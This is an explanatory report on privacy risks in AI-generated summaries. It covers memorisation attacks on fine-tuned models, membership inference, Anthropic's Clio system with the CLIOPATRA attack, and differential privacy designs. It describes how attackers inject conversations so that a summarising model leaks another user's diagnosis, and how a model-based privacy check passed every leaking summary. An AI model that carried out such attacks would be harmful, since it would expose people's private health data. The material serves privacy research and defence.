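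One of the restored emails suggests that OPT was instead using names from other Enron emails. It had just been fine-tuned on thousands of them, and the same colleagues often write to one another. The altered version of the email had lost people's surnames but kept several first names. OPT supplied the correct full names of the sender and three recipients, but it also added someone who hadn't received the email and got the date and time wrong. An employee who knows a company's staff could similarly work out full names from a summary that mentions "Jeff" and "Sandra".

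General knowledge has a similar effect. Claude 3 Opus restored a garbled passage about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest and added the dates of the semi-finals, which the source excerpt doesn't give. It may have remembered the article, or it may just have known about the event. The distinction matters for private text because a model has no such general knowledge of Maria Lopez.

Pang and colleagues also tested paraphrases, which are closer to summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored a missing detail in about 31% of them. This rate is lower, but the paraphrases had kept most of the details, so an attacker would have less to recover. Models could also introduce errors. When a paraphrase gave the correct year and city of the Eurovision contest, Llama 3 70B changed both to wrong ones.

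A cleaner test of memory compares two models that differ only in whether they have seen the private facts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sleeping Secrets* with names and email addresses from Enron. They taught models the pairs, then trained them on unrelated Wikipedia text, after which the models gave fewer of the addresses when asked. Further fine-tuning on the models' own guesses brought back some of the lost addresses, raising recovery by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models, even though the researchers supplied no real addresses as examples in this step.

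In the comparison, the same fine-tuning raised recovery from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the pairs and gave no improvement in a model that hadn't. The cue was a person's name, not a summary, but the result supports the book study's explanation that fine-tuning can make a memory easier to reach but can't create one. Li and colleagues found much weaker recovery when the pairs were random. Many company addresses follow a pattern based on the person's name, which helps the model, but a diagnosis or date of admission has no such pattern.

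### Telling whether a summariser trained on a document

An older line of research studies *membership inference*, in which an adversary who already has a document tries to determine whether a particular summariser was trained on it. The answer can itself be private. If a hospital trained a summariser only on the records of psychiatric patients, learning that Lopez's record was among them would reveal that she was a psychiatric patient.

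Tang, Lueck and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tested this on BART and FLAN-T5, small models that they had trained to summarise. A model trained to match example summaries tends to match them more closely for documents it saw in training. The adversary trains a similar summariser on other data, observes how its summaries differ between documents it has and hasn't seen, and looks for the same difference in the target model's summaries.

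The best attack on BART, given both the document and its example summary, was right 67% of the time for radiology reports, 62% for chat dialogues and 53% for news articles, compared with 50% for guessing. Swapping sentences in the document and summarising it again helped a little, because summaries of familiar documents changed less. This also made it possible to attack without the example summary, with accuracy of about 60%, 57% and 51% for the same three types of text.

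The attacks are very confident about a few documents, which these averages don't show. When the researchers allowed only one false alarm per thousand documents, the first attack still identified 305 of the 10,000 radiology reports that the model had trained on, with ten false alarms. For the patients in those 305 reports, an average accuracy of 67% greatly understates the risk.

The researchers then tried two safeguards on the model trained on chat dialogues. Differential privacy adds noise during training, and L2 regularisation discourages large parameter values. The table shows the attack's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a training document above one the model has not seen (50% is guessing), and the quality of the summaries, measured by ROUGE-L.

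| Safeguard | Attack AUC | Summary ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 37.4 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 200$ | 64.1% | 37.2 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 100$ | 54.5% | 32.3 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 50.5% | 27.3 |
| L2 regularisation, medium | 59.3% | 34.3 |
| L2 regularisation, strong | 52.6% | 29.1 |

Both safeguards weakened the attack, but the settings that brought its success close to that of guessing also lowered the summaries' ROUGE-L score by more than a fifth. Stopping training after three passes through the data, instead of the five that gave the best summaries, reduced the attack's success with little loss in summary quality. But a developer would have to run the attack to find out when to stop. Training on more documents also made the attack less successful.

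Tang and colleagues considered membership inference a limited threat and asked researchers to prioritise attacks that extract text. The book study and *Sleeping Secrets* later tested extraction on models not specially trained to summarise. According to Li and colleagues, research from 2025 found that fine-tuning a model on machine-generated text can make extraction and membership inference easier.

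### Documents that no model has seen

These attacks can extract memorized text from a document only if the document was in a model's training data. If the note about Lopez has stayed in the hospital's files, a model given the summary cannot have memorized "Tuesday" or "lithium" from the note.

If a hospital trains its own summariser on patient records, the model could memorise them. Anyone able to fine-tune that model, or a leaked copy of it, could then try to recover the records, using each published summary as a possible cue. The hospital can avoid this risk by using a summariser that was never trained on patient records.

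## Summaries of many users' conversations

AI companies also publish *cluster summaries*, which each describe a group of similar conversations from many users. If Maria Lopez had asked a chatbot about chest pain after stopping her lithium, a cluster summary might report only that a few hundred people had asked about coming off psychiatric medication. A reader could not identify her, as long as the summary describes the whole group and the other conversations in it came from other people.

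The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's, now called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described the original version in *Clio* (2024). Anthropic recently used the system in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) to analyze 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of conversations were specifically about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% of US conversations people asked Claude whom or what to vote for.

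### From conversations to clusters

Clio turns conversations into publishable text in five steps:

1. A small model, originally Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions are to leave out names, locations, phone numbers and other PII, along with all proper nouns.
2. An embedding model converts each of these short summaries into a vector, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups vectors that lie close together.
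3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model, originally Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description.
5. Another model rates each description for privacy, and the system removes the groups that fail.

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with public conversations from WildChat. One user asked why their crewmates in the game Jailbreak wanted to play ranked matches when the top crews were online. The first model's summary kept the name of the game and most of the question. The final cluster was called "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", so most of the detail disappeared only when the system described the group.

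Three of the six summaries printed with these examples contain a proper noun (Jailbreak, England and Minecraft), despite the instruction. None of the three is private, but the small model evidently doesn't always follow the rule. The researchers write that in the fourth step they also tell the larger model to leave out private information, but the prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction. It does include an instruction to describe sensitive topics specifically, because Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse.

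In those safety investigations, Anthropic skips the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. The privacy protections described here therefore apply only to research and published results.

### The developers' own privacy tests

To test these protections on 5,000 conversations with Claude, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate text from three stages of the process on a scale from 1 to 5. Text rated 1 could identify an individual, and text rated 2 could identify a specific organisation or community. Text rated 3 narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, which the researchers consider acceptable.

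| Stage | Share rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | about 10% |
| Summary of each conversation | about 1.5% |
| Cluster summaries | 0% |

By these figures, about 75 of the 5,000 conversation summaries still contained identifying details, which the later steps removed. Almost all the cluster summaries received a 5, and a few received a 4.

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because 5,000 conversations make far fewer clusters. The researchers keep the number of clusters secret, but their cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, which would mean about 50 clusters here. Finding no failures among 50 clusters is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. (A table in the appendix gives the sample as 25,000 conversations, which would lower that limit to about 1%.)

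The result also depends on the model that did the rating. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 examples, about half of them private, and it classified 98% correctly. They made the private examples by inserting fictional identifying details, such as names and addresses, into harmless cluster summaries. The test therefore shows that the model detects such details, but not whether it would detect a description that a neighbour would recognise even though it names nobody. Clio's final privacy check also uses a model with the same rating scale, so the evaluation would probably miss any leak that this check misses.

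The researchers acknowledge two remaining risks. Identifying details might survive if several steps fail on the same text, and a summary might reveal something sensitive about a whole community without exposing any one member. Anthropic is less cautious on a help page for users, where it says its testing validated that Clio's outputs contain no identifiable private information. Finding no leaks in one sample can't establish that all outputs are free of such information.

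### Minimum group size and planted strings

Mehta's *CanaryBench* tests whether a simpler system leaks unique strings, called canaries, by copying them into cluster summaries. Mehta generated 3,000 single-message conversations on 24 topics and planted canaries in them at a rate of 60%. The canaries included fake email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses and short unique phrases. The system sorted the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained at least one canary.

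Mehta describes extractive summaries, which quote example messages from a cluster, and summaries that list only the cluster's main keywords. Mehta reports results only for extractive summaries, first with no defence and then with two defences together: a minimum group size of 25 and redaction of strings that match certain patterns.

| | No defence | Minimum of 25, plus redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters published | 54 | 32 |
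| Published clusters containing canaries | 52 | 32 |
| Clusters whose summary leaked a canary | 50 (96%) | 0 |
| Canaries in published clusters | 1,835 | 1,699 |
| Canaries leaked | 51 (2.8%) | 0 |

Without a defence, almost every summary exposed somebody's canary, but any particular canary had only a 2.8% chance of appearing, because each summary quotes just a few messages. The share of summaries that leak matters to a company deciding whether to publish them, while the 2.8% is closer to the risk for one user. The keyword summaries are an example of a safer method, since they quote nobody, but Mehta reports no leakage figures for them.

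Mehta didn't test the two defences separately, but the table suggests that redaction provided nearly all the protection. The 22 clusters below the minimum size held only 136 canaries in total. The other 32 clusters all contained canaries, and only two clusters with canaries had avoided a leak in the undefended run. If the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 larger ones had leaked without redaction.

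Redaction also had an unusual advantage because its patterns included strings that looked like the canaries. Mehta notes that redaction would still miss descriptions that identify someone indirectly.

A minimum group size also helps by preventing very narrow descriptions. A summary of five conversations about stopping lithium before going to hospital might describe Lopez closely enough for a neighbour to recognise her, whereas a summary of 25 has to be more general. This protection depends on the conversations coming from different people. Mehta's minimum counts only conversations, so one frequent user could fill a group alone, while Clio also counts accounts.

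Setting a minimum cluster size loses detail. In Mehta's test, it removed 41% of the clusters. Anthropic merges some groups that are too small to publish. This keeps them in the results, but a published cluster may then combine unrelated activities.

Counting accounts doesn't solve the problem either, because one person can have several. A minimum group size is a form of *k-anonymity*, the rule that a person's released data must be indistinguishable from that of at least $k-1$ others. This rule is vulnerable to active attackers, who add data of their own. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant, points out in *Research highlight* that researchers have known about this weakness for decades. Tamkin and colleagues didn't list it among Clio's risks.

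### Adding conversations to learn a diagnosis

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai and colleagues tested an attack by an outsider who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker adds conversations to the data, then reads the published cluster summaries to find the person's diagnosis. The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of Clio and used no real patients.

They drew 100 artificial patients from a synthetic medical database and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a realistic chat for each one. In every run, they placed one of these chats among 1,000 real WildChat conversations and set the minimum group size to 50. They repeated the experiment with four families of models running the system. The adversary had a list of the 47 possible diseases and used either a simple word search or a language model to extract the diagnosis from the published summaries.

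For the baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed each diagnosis from the same facts without seeing any summaries and was right for 22% of the patients.

| Models running the system | Symptoms left in conversation summary | Disease left in conversation summary | Diagnosis recovered by word search | Diagnosis recovered by language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 92% | 73% | 71% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 | 42% | 39% | 37% | 44% |
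| Llama 3 | 51% | 51% | 37% | 42% |
| Claude | 27% | 49% | 34% | 39% |

The middle columns cover the short summaries from Clio's first step, which the system never publishes. The patient's disease appeared in 39% to 73% of them. Including it didn't clearly break the instructions, which give names and locations as examples of what to omit but don't mention illnesses. The patient's gender also appeared in more than half of the summaries for every model family. The published summaries were safe only if later steps removed these details.

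Some of the recovered diagnoses were lucky guesses, because the adversary used the baseline whenever the summaries revealed nothing useful. If those guesses were right 22% of the time, the summaries revealed about a fifth of the diagnoses with the Claude models and about three quarters with Qwen.

When the adversary could abstain instead of guessing, every answer it gave was correct. This makes the attack more dangerous than it seems from the 39% figure, since the adversary would know which diagnoses to believe. The true precision may be slightly below 100%, because the result for the Claude models is probably based on only about 20 answers.

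An adversary who knew more about the patient succeeded more often. When the adversary knew five symptoms, the success rate was close to 100% with the Qwen models, although the baseline also rose, to 50%.

Annamalai and colleagues then ran Clio's privacy check on 205 cluster summaries from which they had extracted a diagnosis. The check should have removed them, but it passed all 205 and gave 57% of them the highest rating. The model's reasons included the absence of names and locations, and that many people share the same age, gender or illness. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every check made no difference. This fits how Tamkin and colleagues had validated their rating model, because they used details that identify someone on their own, whereas here the adversary supplied part of the identification.

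The attack was much weaker on larger collections. The figures below are for the Claude models, with an adversary who knows five symptoms, so guessing alone succeeds half the time.

| Conversations analysed | Diagnoses recovered | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 54% | 4 points |
| 100,000 | 52% | 2 points |

Among 100,000 conversations, the summaries revealed the disease of only two of the 100 targets. More conversations mean more groups, so the adversary's conversations are less likely to be grouped with the target's. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a few patients is a serious breach, because a privacy system should protect the person at greatest risk as well as the average user.

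### Anthropic's response and the outside audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Clio's developers. By their account, Anthropic's team commented on how feasible the attack would be and acknowledged the overall risk. The team was exploring better filters for sensitive content in both conversation and cluster summaries, and tighter limits on who can use the system. Annamalai and colleagues doubt these measures will be enough without a formal privacy guarantee.

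In August 2026, Anthropic published its own assessment of this kind of attack and called it possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. The company announces the period a study covers only after the study ends, so an adversary would have to add conversations without knowing when to do so or what question the researchers were asking. The added conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough group, and pass automated and human review.

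This assessment accompanied the results of the pilot for outside researchers. Anthropic let a Stanford lab study how people work with Claude and an Oxford lab study how they feel while using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time Claude saves programmers. None of the three groups could run the system on Claude conversations themselves. They first tested their questions on WildChat, and Anthropic then ran the studies on conversations from April and May.

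Anthropic's employees read every cluster summary before sharing it, a check that the 2024 design didn't include. They altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, for example when a summary described how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more, to try to identify users or otherwise breach Anthropic's threat model. It identified no users and found no other breach.

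The auditors linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because the summary had kept distinctive phrases from the tool. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy violation, since the link didn't point to a specific person or organisation. But the phrases had survived two rounds of rewriting, and the same could happen with other text that many people paste into a chatbot. If hundreds of patients asked Claude to explain the same hospital leaflet, for example, the cluster summary might reveal which hospital wrote it.

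Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially and to make summaries less likely to repeat distinctive wording. It will also try the auditors' linking method on future releases.

The audit doesn't settle the dispute over *CLIOPATRA*, because the two tests involved different kinds of attacker. Imperial's auditors worked from finished clusters, so they couldn't add conversations, and the threat model they were given covers only an outsider who reads what Anthropic publishes. Annamalai and colleagues think an attacker could realistically add conversations, because Tamkin and colleagues had themselves found groups of automated accounts using Claude in a coordinated way. The audit is good evidence that an outsider would struggle to identify anyone from these particular clusters, but it provides little evidence about what an outsider could learn by adding conversations beforehand.

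### Risks at different scales

The artificial patients probably made the attack easier. One model wrote all the chats from the same kind of profile, and each chat was about a medical problem with a single diagnosis from a list the adversary had. Lopez might instead mention her lithium while asking for help with a complaint to her employer. Clio puts each conversation in one group, so it could group hers with other workplace complaints and leave out the drug. But real users may also reveal details much more distinctive than age and gender.

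Anthropic's larger datasets also make the attack harder. Its recent studies used about 250,000 conversations each, compared with at most 100,000 in the experiment. The experiment also guaranteed that the target's chat was in the data. Anthropic doesn't say what share of its traffic it samples, but if it sampled one conversation in a hundred, Lopez's would usually be left out. Combined with the 2% success rate among 100,000 conversations, that sampling rate would expose about one target in 5,000, or fewer if sampling also removed some of the adversary's conversations.

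Sampling is less of an obstacle for an adversary who can abstain, because, as Annamalai and colleagues point out, they can add more conversations and answer only when the attack works. Most users still face little danger from a single study because the sampling rate is low, but a person who is deliberately targeted can't rely on that low rate for protection.

Anthropic's argument about timing is stronger for a one-off study than for a regular report. An adversary would have trouble anticipating a new question from an Oxford lab, but a company that published answers to the same question every month would reveal both the question and the schedule.

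The privacy risk also depends on who can read the results. Desfontaines allowed that Clio might not need a formal guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. That reasoning doesn't apply to the clusters from the pilot, which anyone can now read. Keeping the results internal isn't a complete defence either, since Annamalai and colleagues suggest that an outsider could add the conversations and a curious employee could read the results.

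The danger is greatest for smaller organisations that copy the design. Annamalai and colleagues consider any version that runs on 1,000 or 10,000 conversations inherently unsafe. A hospital that summarised a thousand patient chats every month would probably include every chat, so sampling would protect nobody. Some of the employees reading the results would also know the patients. For especially sensitive subjects, Mehta suggests publishing statistics instead of written summaries. The hospital could report how many patients asked about medication, as long as it withheld very small counts.

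## Differential privacy for summaries

The safeguards around cluster summaries are rules of thumb, and Annamalai and colleagues showed that several of them can fail on the same conversation. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 for statistical databases, instead adds enough randomness that no single person's data can change the output much. It sets a mathematical limit on that change, which holds regardless of what model an adversary uses or what they already know.

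A procedure $M$ is *ε-differentially private* if, for every two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D_2) \in O]$$

Researchers call $\varepsilon$ the *privacy budget*. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the output cannot depend on the data. At $\varepsilon = 1$, changing one person's data can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely, and at $\varepsilon = 8$, about 3,000 times. A common looser version adds a small probability $\delta$ to the right-hand side to allow for rare outputs that exceed the limit.

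Suppose a neighbour thinks that Maria Lopez has one of 47 diseases, all equally likely, and then reads a private summary of many patients' records. The odds on any one disease start at 1 to 46. By Bayes' rule, the summary can multiply them by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so the neighbour's confidence can't exceed

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 46}$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ this cap is 5.6%, up from 2.1% before reading. At $\varepsilon = 8$ it is about 98%, which hardly protects her. A real system may leak much less than its cap allows, but differential privacy doesn't guarantee that.

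These figures apply when the two datasets are identical except that one replaces Lopez's record with a record listing another disease. Many papers instead compare the data with and without her record. Under that definition, a swap counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so $2\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon$ and the cap rises.

| ε | Cap if the guarantee covers a swap | Cap if it covers adding or removing a record |
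|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 14% |
| 3 | 30% | 90% |
| 5 | 76% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% |

The meaning of $\varepsilon$ also depends on what counts as one person's data, which may be a word, a document, a conversation or everything a user has written. If a system protects single conversations at $\varepsilon = 1$ and Lopez had ten of them, the guarantee for all ten together is a weaker $\varepsilon = 10$.

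Privacy loss from repeated releases adds up in the same way. A hospital that published a monthly summary of the same records at $\varepsilon = 1$ would reach $\varepsilon = 12$ within a year. *PRIVATE-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a system that answers questions from private documents. If the loss from every answer is added up, useful results could require $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$. The system instead counts loss against a document only when a question retrieves that document, which let it answer hundreds of questions at about $\varepsilon = 10$.

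### One document or many

When a hospital summarises a single record, that record is the whole dataset, and every other possible record is a neighbouring dataset. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a note about a broken wrist would have to be at least 37% as likely to produce any given summary as Lopez's note. Such a summary would be useless to a doctor, because if it had to name one of 47 equally likely diseases, it could be right at most 5.6% of the time. The same limit applies to a neighbour who reads the summary, since both see the same text. Naming the right disease 95% of the time requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least 6.8, and protecting ten such facts separately at that level would bring the total $\varepsilon$ to 68.

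A summary of many people's documents can satisfy differential privacy with a small $\varepsilon$ because it doesn't have to be accurate about any one person. Suppose 300 patients asked a hospital's chatbot about coming off lithium. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the hospital can add random noise that typically changes the count by about 1, and the published figure is just as useful. Any one patient's conversation changes the count by at most 1, so the noise hides it. If only two patients had asked, the same noise would make the figure too inaccurate to be useful.

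### Urania

Tamkin and colleagues had written that Clio's rich descriptions made formal guarantees difficult. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe a system from Google that gets round the difficulty by letting very little information reach the model that writes the descriptions:

1. As in Clio, models summarise each conversation and turn the summary into a vector.
2. A private version of the k-means algorithm finds the cluster centres. Each conversation then joins the nearest centre, but the system keeps these assignments secret.
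3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
5. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent words.
6. A model receives only these keywords and writes a title of up to ten words and a two-sentence description.

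The budgets for the centres, the sizes and the keyword counts add up to the total $\varepsilon$. The final step uses none of the budget, because anything computed from a private output alone is just as private, a rule called *post-processing*. The keyword list also needs protection, since a list drawn from the conversations could include a rare surname. Liu and colleagues either take the list from public conversations or use part of the budget to select words that many private conversations share.

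This design also blocks the attack in *CLIOPATRA*. In Clio, one model reads many users' summaries together, so an adversary can insert a conversation with instructions to reveal the contents of another. In the six steps above, no model reads two users' conversations together. The inequality also holds regardless of what else is in the data, including conversations that the adversary wrote.

The software may not meet the privacy guarantee. According to an appendix, the implementation sometimes selected example summaries from neighbouring clusters, and the guarantee would fail if those summaries reached the final model. However, the paper's prompt for that step has a slot only for keywords.

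Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with a simplified version of Clio with no formal privacy guarantee. The $\varepsilon$ totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Urania setting | Total ε | Baseline's topics covered | Judge prefers Urania's summary | Similarity to the nearest baseline summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
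| No noise | – | 91% | – | 0.76 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% | 62% | 0.75 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% | 65% | 0.75 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% | 69% | 0.75 |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% | 64% | 0.77 |

Most of the topics disappeared as the privacy budget tightened, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private clustering, which placed many centres far from any conversation. The missing topics didn't lower the similarity score, because it only compares each surviving summary with its closest match in the baseline.

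The judge's preference for Urania is weak evidence of quality. The judge was a language model, and when it scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The baseline filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because the word "Russian" was not on the keyword list.

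The privacy test is just as inconclusive. Liu and colleagues made up 99 harmless conversations, added a medical one in half of 200 runs, and checked whether any published summary resembled it. This attack's AUC was 0.58 against the baseline and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is guessing. With so few runs, chance could easily produce that gap. The attack was also very simple, and the baseline lacked Clio's minimum group size and privacy check. Urania ran at $\varepsilon = 21$, a budget so large that the formal guarantee provides almost no protection.

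Even at $\varepsilon = 5$, the strictest setting in the table, the cap on an attacker's chance of guessing correctly in the 47-disease example is 99.8%. The cap is this high because Urania's guarantee covers adding or removing a conversation, so replacing one counts as two changes. At these privacy budgets, much of the practical protection probably comes from the 200-word vocabulary.

A smaller privacy budget would need more data. At the high-privacy setting, the noise added to each keyword count has a scale of 5. With 200 keywords, that noise will typically raise the count of some word nobody used to about 25, so the keyword counts for a cluster of 25 conversations would be mostly noise. The baseline's clusters averaged about 150 conversations. At that size, a hospital with a thousand chats a month would get six or seven clusters.

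Differential privacy does not prevent some harms, however small $\varepsilon$ is. If a summary revealed that patients at one clinic generally take lithium, a neighbour who knew that Lopez went there would suspect that she takes it too. The neighbour could draw the same conclusion even if Lopez had never used the chatbot. Differential privacy limits what her own data add to the summary, but it does not hide facts that hold for a whole group. Urania's guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting users with many conversations to future work.

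### Private semantic plans

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes DP-SPIN, a system that protects all of a user's records together and doesn't use clusters. It starts from a fixed list of concepts, which must come from public data or from records outside the protected collection. For each record, it then divides a total weight of at most 1 among the few concepts that fit best. In the paper's example, it assigns a restaurant review weights of 0.45 for "long wait", 0.35 for "friendly staff" and 0.20 for "food quality".

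The system adds up each concept's weights across the collection, adds noise to each total and keeps the ten largest. These ten concepts and their noisy totals are the *semantic plan*, and the model that writes the summary receives no other private information. A separate program can check the text against the plan and reject, for example, a claim that one complaint is more common than another when the totals don't support it. If every attempt fails this check, the system fills in a template.

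To protect a user, DP-SPIN adds up the weights from all of that user's records and scales the result down to a fixed maximum, which limits the influence of even someone with fifty reviews. With a maximum of 1 and noise added to the full list of totals, the plans for Amazon and Yelp reviews kept nearly all the weight of the true top ten concepts at every privacy budget tested. A variant that first chose the concepts privately did worse at small budgets.

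Razeghi also had a language model score summaries made at $\varepsilon = 1$, with one record as the protected unit. Each cell gives the average insight score, then the average faithfulness score, both out of 5.

| Method | Consumer complaints | Amazon beauty reviews | Yelp restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic plan | 3.7, 4.7 | 4.0, 5.0 | 3.3, 5.0 |
| Noisy keyword counts | 3.0, 5.0 | 3.7, 5.0 | 4.0, 5.0 |
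| Noisy category counts | 4.0, 5.0 | 3.3, 5.0 | 3.3, 5.0 |
| Urania-style system | 4.0, 3.7 | 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0, 3.7 |

Semantic plans were more faithful than the Urania-style system but no better overall than counting keywords or categories. Each average comes from only three summaries, and the Urania-style system was Razeghi's adaptation because no public code existed. The judge compared each summary with what its writer had received rather than the original records, so a plan that left out most of what people complained about could still earn a perfect score for faithfulness.

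Most of these runs used 2,000 records, far fewer than Urania's. At $\varepsilon = 1$, Laplace noise typically shifts each total by about 1, which makes little difference to a concept that appears in hundreds of records. Rare concepts still drop out. When Razeghi planted records about a test concept, the concept seldom made the top ten until there were many such records.

DP-SPIN gains this efficiency by working from a fixed list of concepts, so it can't discover new ones. If "stopping lithium" had not been on the list, it would not have appeared in the summary, however many patients asked about it. The plan also loses the connections between facts. One Amazon summary reports high support for "sensitive skin" and for "waste money", but the plan doesn't show whether the same reviewers mentioned both. The privacy guarantee covers only the published output. The organisation running the system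 still reads every record, and so would any outside company whose model assigned the concepts, so the organisation would have to trust that company with the raw text.

### Noise added word by word

Neither system helps a hospital that wants to share a single note. One older approach protects each word separately. It converts the word into an embedding, adds noise to the vector and outputs the word nearest to the result. Another version lists possible substitutes and picks one at random, favouring those with similar meanings.

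Most of these methods use a relaxed guarantee that takes account of the distance $d$ between two words:

$$\Pr[M(x) = z] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon\, d(x, x')}\, \Pr[M(x') = z]$$

The method therefore has to make "lithium" hard to distinguish from other drug names, but not from words with unrelated meanings. The privacy budgets of the words also add up. At $\varepsilon = 1$ per word, a 600-word record has a total budget of 600, which makes the guarantee for the whole document very weak.

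Context weakens the protection further because the method changes each word independently, while the words of a real text depend on one another. Let $w_1, \dots, w_n$ be the original words and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the noisy ones. Then

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \;\propto\; p(w_1, \dots, w_n) \prod_{i} p(z_i \mid w_i)$$

The product describes the noise, and an adversary who knows the method can calculate it. The other factor is the plausibility of the whole text, which a language model can estimate. If the noisy note reads "admitted with chest sorrow after stopping her sodium", "pain" is by far the most likely original for "sorrow", and a drug is more plausible than "sodium".

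*The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* measures the extent of this using the three-example attack that needs no training. In one test, the researchers altered 709 posts from a mental health forum with CMP, a method that adds noise to embeddings, and had Llama 3.3 70B try to restore them. They then searched the collection with each original post and recorded the rank of its altered or restored version as a fraction of the collection's size. A score of 0 means that version always ranked first, and random guessing would give about 0.5.

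| ε per word | ε for the whole post | Similarity to the original, noisy → restored | Average rank, noisy → restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 304 | 0.08 → 0.41 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| 10 | 3,049 | 0.43 → 0.59 | 0.30 → 0.14 |
| 20 | 6,098 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.14 → 0.07 |

In the first row, similarity rose fivefold, but the restored posts were no easier to match to their originals. Llama had apparently written typical mental health posts, which resemble any other post on the subject. With less noise, the rank also improved, so Llama was recovering something specific to each post. The posts were public, so Llama may have memorised them, which would inflate these results.

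An Enron email that mentions Karen, a weekend in Bolinas and a birthday shows both outcomes. At $\varepsilon = 20$ per word, GPT-4o mini restored a message about talking to Karen and going to Bolinas but moved the trip to the next day. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it wrote fluent nonsense about Collingwood fans and pesticides, but "Bolinas" was still in the text because the noise hadn't changed it. Rare words can have few close neighbours among the embeddings, so the nearest word to the noisy vector may still be the original. Names of people and small places are often rare words of this kind.

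The same study also uses the restoration step as a defence, in which the data holder restores the noisy text and publishes only the restored version. Under the post-processing rule, this uses no extra privacy budget. To test the effect, the researchers tried to identify the author of each text with two classifiers, one trained on ordinary writing and the other on text that had gone through the same treatment. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini.

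| Texts and method | ε per word | Authors identified, classifier trained on ordinary text, noisy → restored | Authors identified, classifier trained on treated text, noisy → restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, CMP | 1 | 20% → 11% | 74% → 26% |
| Yelp reviews, CMP | 20 | 56% → 52% | 84% → 77% |
| Yelp reviews, 1-Diffractor | 0.1 | 47% → 59% | 88% → 81% |
| Enron emails, CMP | 1 | 7% → 10% | 21% → 13% |
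| Enron emails, CMP | 20 | 15% → 29% | 33% → 31% |

The last column matters more, because an adversary who knows the method can train a classifier on treated text. Restoration lowered that classifier's success in every row, most of all under heavy noise. Word-by-word replacement keeps a text's length and may keep other habits of the author, and a model that rewrites the text removes some of these clues. But restoration raised the first classifier's success in three of the five rows, probably because restored text looks more like the ordinary writing that classifier was trained on.

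Restored text reads much better than noisy text, but it isn't always more useful. A classifier that sorted mental health posts into four topics scored 72% on the original posts, 69% on posts with light noise (CMP at $\varepsilon = 20$) and 57% after GPT-4o mini had restored those noisy posts. The model had evidently replaced some correct clues with plausible wrong ones. A hospital using this defence would also need to show the model examples that aren't private. The experiments used three real texts from each collection as examples, which post-processing wouldn't protect.

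The main advantage of adding noise to individual words over Urania and DP-SPIN is that it doesn't require a large collection of texts. But privacy settings strict enough to hide a note's content also destroy that content, so a clinician couldn't use either version of the note to treat a patient.

### Rewriting a document from semantic triples

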